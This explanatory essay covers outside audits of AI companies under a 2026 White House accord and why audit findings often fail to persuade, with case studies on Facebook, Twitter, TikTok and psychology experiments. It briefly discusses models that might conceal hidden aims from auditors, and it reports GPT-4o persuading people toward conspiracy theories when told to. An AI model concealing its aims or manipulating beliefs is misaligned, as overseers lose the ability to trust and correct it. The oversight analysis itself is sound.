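Outside audits are about to spread to companies that have had few of them. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord covers current systems too.

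The scope of the audits is not yet settled. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. If auditors are to check those controls, they will examine whether a company has procedures and follows them. A company could pass such an audit even if nobody had looked for a hidden aim in its models.

Cotra doubts that the industry is ready for auditing in the usual sense, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She would prefer that outsiders investigate open questions and publish their findings. This approach suits the search for hidden agendas, since an auditor with a checklist will mostly find problems someone has already thought of. But a regulator deciding whether a company has kept a promise still needs a verdict, and Anthropic's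 claims about its monitoring are specific enough for outsiders to test.

The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would at least make it clear what kind of audit a company had bought. The accord requires an auditor, but a company could meet that requirement with an audit at the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues say cannot detect intentional concealment. In its October review, METR checked an argument on paper, so the review would not qualify even for the lowest level if that level requires tests of the model. METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic went much deeper, but it was about the speed of research. METR has not published a comparable investigation of whether Anthropic's models have hidden aims.

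## Why audit findings often fail to change minds

An auditor who reaches a sound conclusion may convince nobody. METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic's evidence, yet Gyges doubted that METR was a meaningful check on the company. A weak audit makes the problem worse. In 2019, for example, Facebook released a review of its alleged bias against conservatives that satisfied neither conservatives nor their opponents.

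### Facebook's review of its alleged bias

In May 2018 Facebook asked Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate conservatives' complaints. They interviewed about 133 conservative politicians, organisations and individuals. In *Covington Interim Report*, Kyl (2019) sorted the complaints into six groups, covering the ranking of posts, the rules on content, the rules on advertising, the enforcement of each set of rules, and the politics of Facebook's staff.

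Kyl did not check whether the complaints were true. In an interview with Bluey (2019), *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias*, he said that Facebook had not asked his firm to check, and that the firm would have had to go through Facebook's algorithms and decisions to do so. His team had also chosen to interview people who had criticised Facebook or probably would if asked. The review could therefore show what conservatives suspected, but not whether Facebook treated them worse than liberals.

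At least one of the complaints was testable. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that a user's friends and family commented on, and several people believed this had cut the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news. Facebook could have kept a random group of users on the old ranking and compared the outlets' reach under each, as Twitter did with its holdout group. Kyl's report contains no such comparison.

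Republican senator Josh Hawley called Facebook's audit of anti-conservative bias "a smokescreen disguised as a solution". In *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook's Conservative Bias Audit*, Hawley (2019) wanted Facebook to let a trusted third party examine its algorithm, key documents and moderation rules, and to publish the results. Brent Bozell of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, complained that the audit report admitted no wrongdoing. On the left, MediaJustice objected in *Facebook report on anti-conservative bias promotes false narrative* that the audit report offered no evidence of actual bias. In *Facebook is gaslighting all of us with its audit*, Molloy (2019) accused the company of giving in to the right by holding the audit at all.

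HuffPost reported that the audit had found no evidence of bias at Facebook. Mother Jones' *Conservative report on Facebook provides no information at all* (2019) more accurately pointed out that Kyl had not looked for any. A set of interviews would have produced no proof of bias whether or not Facebook was biased, so the lack of proof has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. MediaJustice also cited studies by Media Matters, a liberal group, in which conservative posts performed as well as other posts or better, but those posts might have performed better still under a different ranking.

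Facebook relaxed a ban on advertisements showing medical tubes, which had blocked anti-abortion ads about premature babies, and hired staff to deal with smaller organisations' complaints. The Washington Times (2019) reported that these changes fell far short of what conservatives had hoped for. Kyl thought Facebook might never be able to do enough to satisfy them.

### What Americans believe about censorship by platforms

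The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times how likely it is that social media sites intentionally censor political views they find objectionable. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) gives the newest results by party, from a survey of 10,133 adults in February 2024. The table shows the percentage who considered such censorship very or somewhat likely. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

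| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72 | 85 | 62 |
| 2020 | 73 | 90 | 59 |
| 2022 | 77 | 92 | 66 |
| 2024 | 83 | 93 | 74 |

Twitter announced in October 2021 that its ranking had helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six countries. Republican suspicion did not fall afterwards, but most people surveyed had probably never heard of the study. A Republican could also accept everything in Twitter's paper and still answer "very likely", because Pew's question includes removals and bans, which the study could not measure. Platforms had openly removed political posts and suspended Donald Trump while he was president.

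The figure rose by 15 points among Democrats between 2020 and 2024. Musk bought Twitter during that time, which may explain part of the rise, though Pew did not ask people why they held their views. The parties also disagreed about which side the companies favoured. In 2024, 71% of Republicans thought big technology companies favoured liberals. Half of Democrats thought the companies treated both sides equally, but the share who thought they favoured conservatives had grown from 16% in 2018 to 25%.

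More recent surveys asked somewhat different questions. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (St. Aubin and colleagues, 2026) found that "substantial shares" of adults believed social media companies intentionally kept news from the public. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) found that 69% in June 2026 said these companies had too much political power. *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026) put the figures at 71% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats, down from 84% and 74% in 2024. Pew's addition of telephone interviews in 2026, after using only online questionnaires in 2024, may explain some of the drop. But a change of method alone would not obviously make Republicans' concern fall much more than Democrats', and Trump had returned to office between the two surveys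 with Musk's help.

### Reasonable and unreasonable doubt

Two people can read the same audit, interpret it correctly and still disagree. Suppose an audit detects half of all hidden agendas and wrongly flags 10% of systems that have none. The table shows how the result should change the beliefs of a suspicious reader and a trusting one.

| Probability of an agenda before the audit | After a clean result | After a positive result |
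|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 6% | 36% |

If a clean audit lowers a suspicious reader's belief in a hidden agenda from 90% to 83%, the reader has treated the evidence properly, although a pollster would record no change of mind. But it is inconsistent to become more suspicious whatever the audit finds, because if evidence of a hidden agenda would raise a reader's suspicion, a clean result has to lower it, at least slightly.

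People can reasonably reject an audit because its test was weak, as Hawley could with Kyl's review, or because the auditor depends on the company. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. This can happen without dishonesty, so an auditor's good reputation does not fully answer the worry about who hired the auditor. Facebook was already a client of Kyl's firm, Covington & Burling, and Kyl told Bluey that he had partly wanted to support a client.

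Audits also go out of date. Twitter's results for 2020 reveal little about X's feed today, because X replaced the ranking system in January 2026. Sometimes an audit answers a different question from the doubter's. The Federal Election Commission dismissed the complaint about Gmail without explaining why so much Republican mail had gone to spam, so a campaign that wanted to know what had happened to its mail had no reason to be satisfied. Likewise, someone who suspects ByteDance of wanting to help Trump can accept the skew that Ibrahim and colleagues measured on TikTok and still want evidence of intent.

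Doubt becomes unreasonable when people accept or reject a method because of its result. TikTok compared its hashtags with Instagram's to defend itself against an accusation of bias, and others later used the same kind of comparison against it over China. Anyone who accepted the first comparison but rejected the second needed a reason that applied to only one of them.

Revising a claim after a test is harder to judge. When view counts recovered, people who thought TikTok was blocking videos critical of Trump in January 2026 might have said that the suppression was subtler than they had thought. That may be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence, and the failed prediction should have made them somewhat less confident. If they revise the claim after every test so that no finding could count against it, they have stopped treating it as a question of fact. The Network Contagion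 Research Institute made a better revision when it replaced its count of hashtags with searches from new accounts, because the results could have counted against its claim.

### Experiments on disputed evidence

To study how people handle unwelcome evidence, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates for *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One design compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students, so each design supported deterrence for some readers and contradicted it for others.

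Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better conducted and more convincing, whichever design it used, and by the end they reported holding their original opinions more strongly. Lord and colleagues accepted that people can reasonably be wary of a study that contradicts what they already have good reason to believe. The students' mistake was to judge the evidence by their belief and then count that judgment as further support for it.

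The finding about methods has held up better than the one about opinions. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people said their attitudes had become more extreme, but measurements taken before and after did not show this.

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper tested whether opposing sides see bias in the same reporting. They showed 144 Stanford students American television news about the 1982 massacre in two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Both groups considered the programmes biased against their side, and the students who knew most about the subject saw the most bias.

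The reaction to Kyl's review looks similar, since conservatives saw a whitewash and progressives saw a surrender to conservatives. But the students watched identical news clips, so at least one group must have misjudged them. Kyl's critics could all be partly right, because he had tested nothing and Facebook had given conservatives attention they could use politically.

People usually correct factual beliefs when they see good evidence. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political claims with more than 10,000 participants, and did not find the backfire effect suggested by some early research, in which a correction strengthens a false belief. In a later study by the same researchers, fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable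 more than two weeks later.

Correcting a factual belief may not change the loyalty behind it. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) showed Trump's supporters corrections of claims he had made in the 2016 campaign. Their beliefs became more accurate, but they liked Trump just as much. Similarly, a user might accept an audit's finding that TikTok's zero view counts came from an outage, but distrust its owners as much as before.

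Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) obtained larger changes in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each person for three rounds, responding to that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

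The follow-ups help explain why this worked. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that it lost its effect when they told it to persuade people without using factual evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But in a third follow-up, from 2026, researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories. The number of people an argument persuades is therefore a poor measure of whether it is sound.

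No participant in these experiments saw an audit of an algorithm, so applying the results to audits is an analogy. The analogy with Costello and colleagues' work has an important limit, because their model could draw on a large public record about events such as the moon landing or the September 11 attacks. Someone who suspects X's feed of a hidden agenda may have a specific question that only X's logs could answer, and conversational skill cannot replace that data.

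Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users some moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithm or the juries. But whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

### When a company's denial discredits its users

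The doubters discussed so far might be wrong, but Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, examines cases where users have noticed something real and the company convinces them they haven't. Users complain of shadowbanning when they think a platform has quietly reduced the reach of their posts. Cotter argues that outsiders assume a platform must know its own algorithm best, and that platforms can use this authority to make users doubt what they have seen and to undermine credible criticism. She calls this "black box gaslighting".

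Her title echoes what Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020, as quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. Whether such a denial is true depends on how shadowbanning is defined. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning* explains that platforms generally deny the practice by using the word's 2001 meaning, which was a cruder form of hiding people's posts. Most platforms admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook have been the most open about this and call it a policy on "borderline content".

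Twitter denied in 2018 that it shadowbanned anyone, using a definition that covered only posts hidden from everyone except their author. In December 2022 the journalist Bari Weiss, who had gained access to the company's records under Elon Musk's ownership, published screenshots of its internal labels. One label, on the account of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, read "Do Not Amplify". Conservatives who believed Twitter was limiting some of their accounts had been right. Weiss did not publish a count of similar labels on liberal accounts, so the screenshots are weak evidence that Twitter treated conservatives and liberals differently.

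Cotter's argument is a reason not to treat a company's denial as an audit result, but it doesn't show that users are usually right about the cause of what they observe. In January 2026, TikTok's users were right about the zeros on their videos but probably wrong about why they appeared. An auditor can collect such reports as observations and test the explanations separately. A company could make its denial more believable by being specific, for example by stating that no rule lowered the ranking of a named account between two dates.

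### Judges from both parties

An auditor might also try to design the study to answer the doubters' objection. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang et al., 2024) did this for the complaint that Twitter punished conservatives more often. It examined 9,000 politically active users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group.

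The researchers then examined the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Trump supporters had shared far more links to sites that fact-checkers considered untrustworthy. A conservative might reply that the fact-checkers were biased, and Reason asked who defines misinformation when it covered the study. To address the concern about bias, Mosleh and colleagues had also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans, and from Republicans alone. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the difference remained with both sets of ratings, and data from 16 countries showed similar patterns.

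A rule against sharing links to untrustworthy sites would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters even if Twitter had applied it without regard to party. MIT Sloan (2024), one researcher's business school, concludes that unequal suspensions are not in themselves evidence of biased policies. This does not show that Twitter was fair, because the researchers could not see why it had suspended each account. A bias against conservatives could have widened the gap that a neutral rule would have produced.

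X's Community Notes offer another way to identify misleading posts without relying on professional fact-checkers. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the scheme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The notes date from January 2023 to June 2024 (Oxford Internet Institute, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*), when Musk owned the platform, so it is hard to blame the result on a left-wing company. Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented among X's users, though their posts could still have attracted more notes if more people read them.

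These studies answer a real objection, but neither measured whether Republicans found the answer convincing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, did say that the first study cast doubt on JD Vance's assumption that political bias explained the disparity. The best experimental evidence comes from Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), who showed 1,810 Americans social media posts with different kinds of warning. People on both sides of politics trusted community notes more than a simple flag, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong with the post, and much less because ordinary users had written them. An auditor may gain more trust by showing the reasoning behind each judgment than by advertising a balanced panel.

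### Predictions registered in advance

A registered prediction makes it harder for either side to reinterpret an audit afterwards. Before the test, the company and its critics could each write down what they expect and which result would count against them. They would also have to settle details such as which accounts belong to which party. Ibrahim and colleagues registered their plan for the TikTok audit, so readers could see that they later relaxed one of its requirements. But the company had made no predictions, so it could still dispute the design once it knew the result.

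There is little evidence that registering a study in advance makes people trust its findings more. Field and colleagues (2020) asked 209 academics how much they trusted the findings of studies that had or had not been registered. The results were too ambiguous to show whether registration had any effect, even though academics should understand its purpose better than most people.

Scientists have also tried the more demanding version, in which rivals agree on a test. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers to register opposing predictions, then tested them on 256 people using several kinds of brain measurement. The results, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither camp gave up its theory, but the exercise produced something the disputes over Gmail and TikTok never had,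 a public list of failed predictions that each side had accepted as fair beforehand.

### Auditors whom both sides choose

Hawley's demand for a "trusted third party" does not specify who must trust it. X objected to an expert it said French prosecutors would use, because he had publicly encouraged people to leave the platform. Conservatives would probably object to an auditor whom Facebook picked. Each side could instead name one expert and let those two choose a third, as businesses often do in arbitration. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes the public more willing to accept an audit of an algorithm.

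There is good evidence that changing who selects and pays auditors makes them more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

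A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about a hidden agenda, so the gain might be smaller for AI audits. But under the White House accord, AI companies will hire their own auditors, which resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat.
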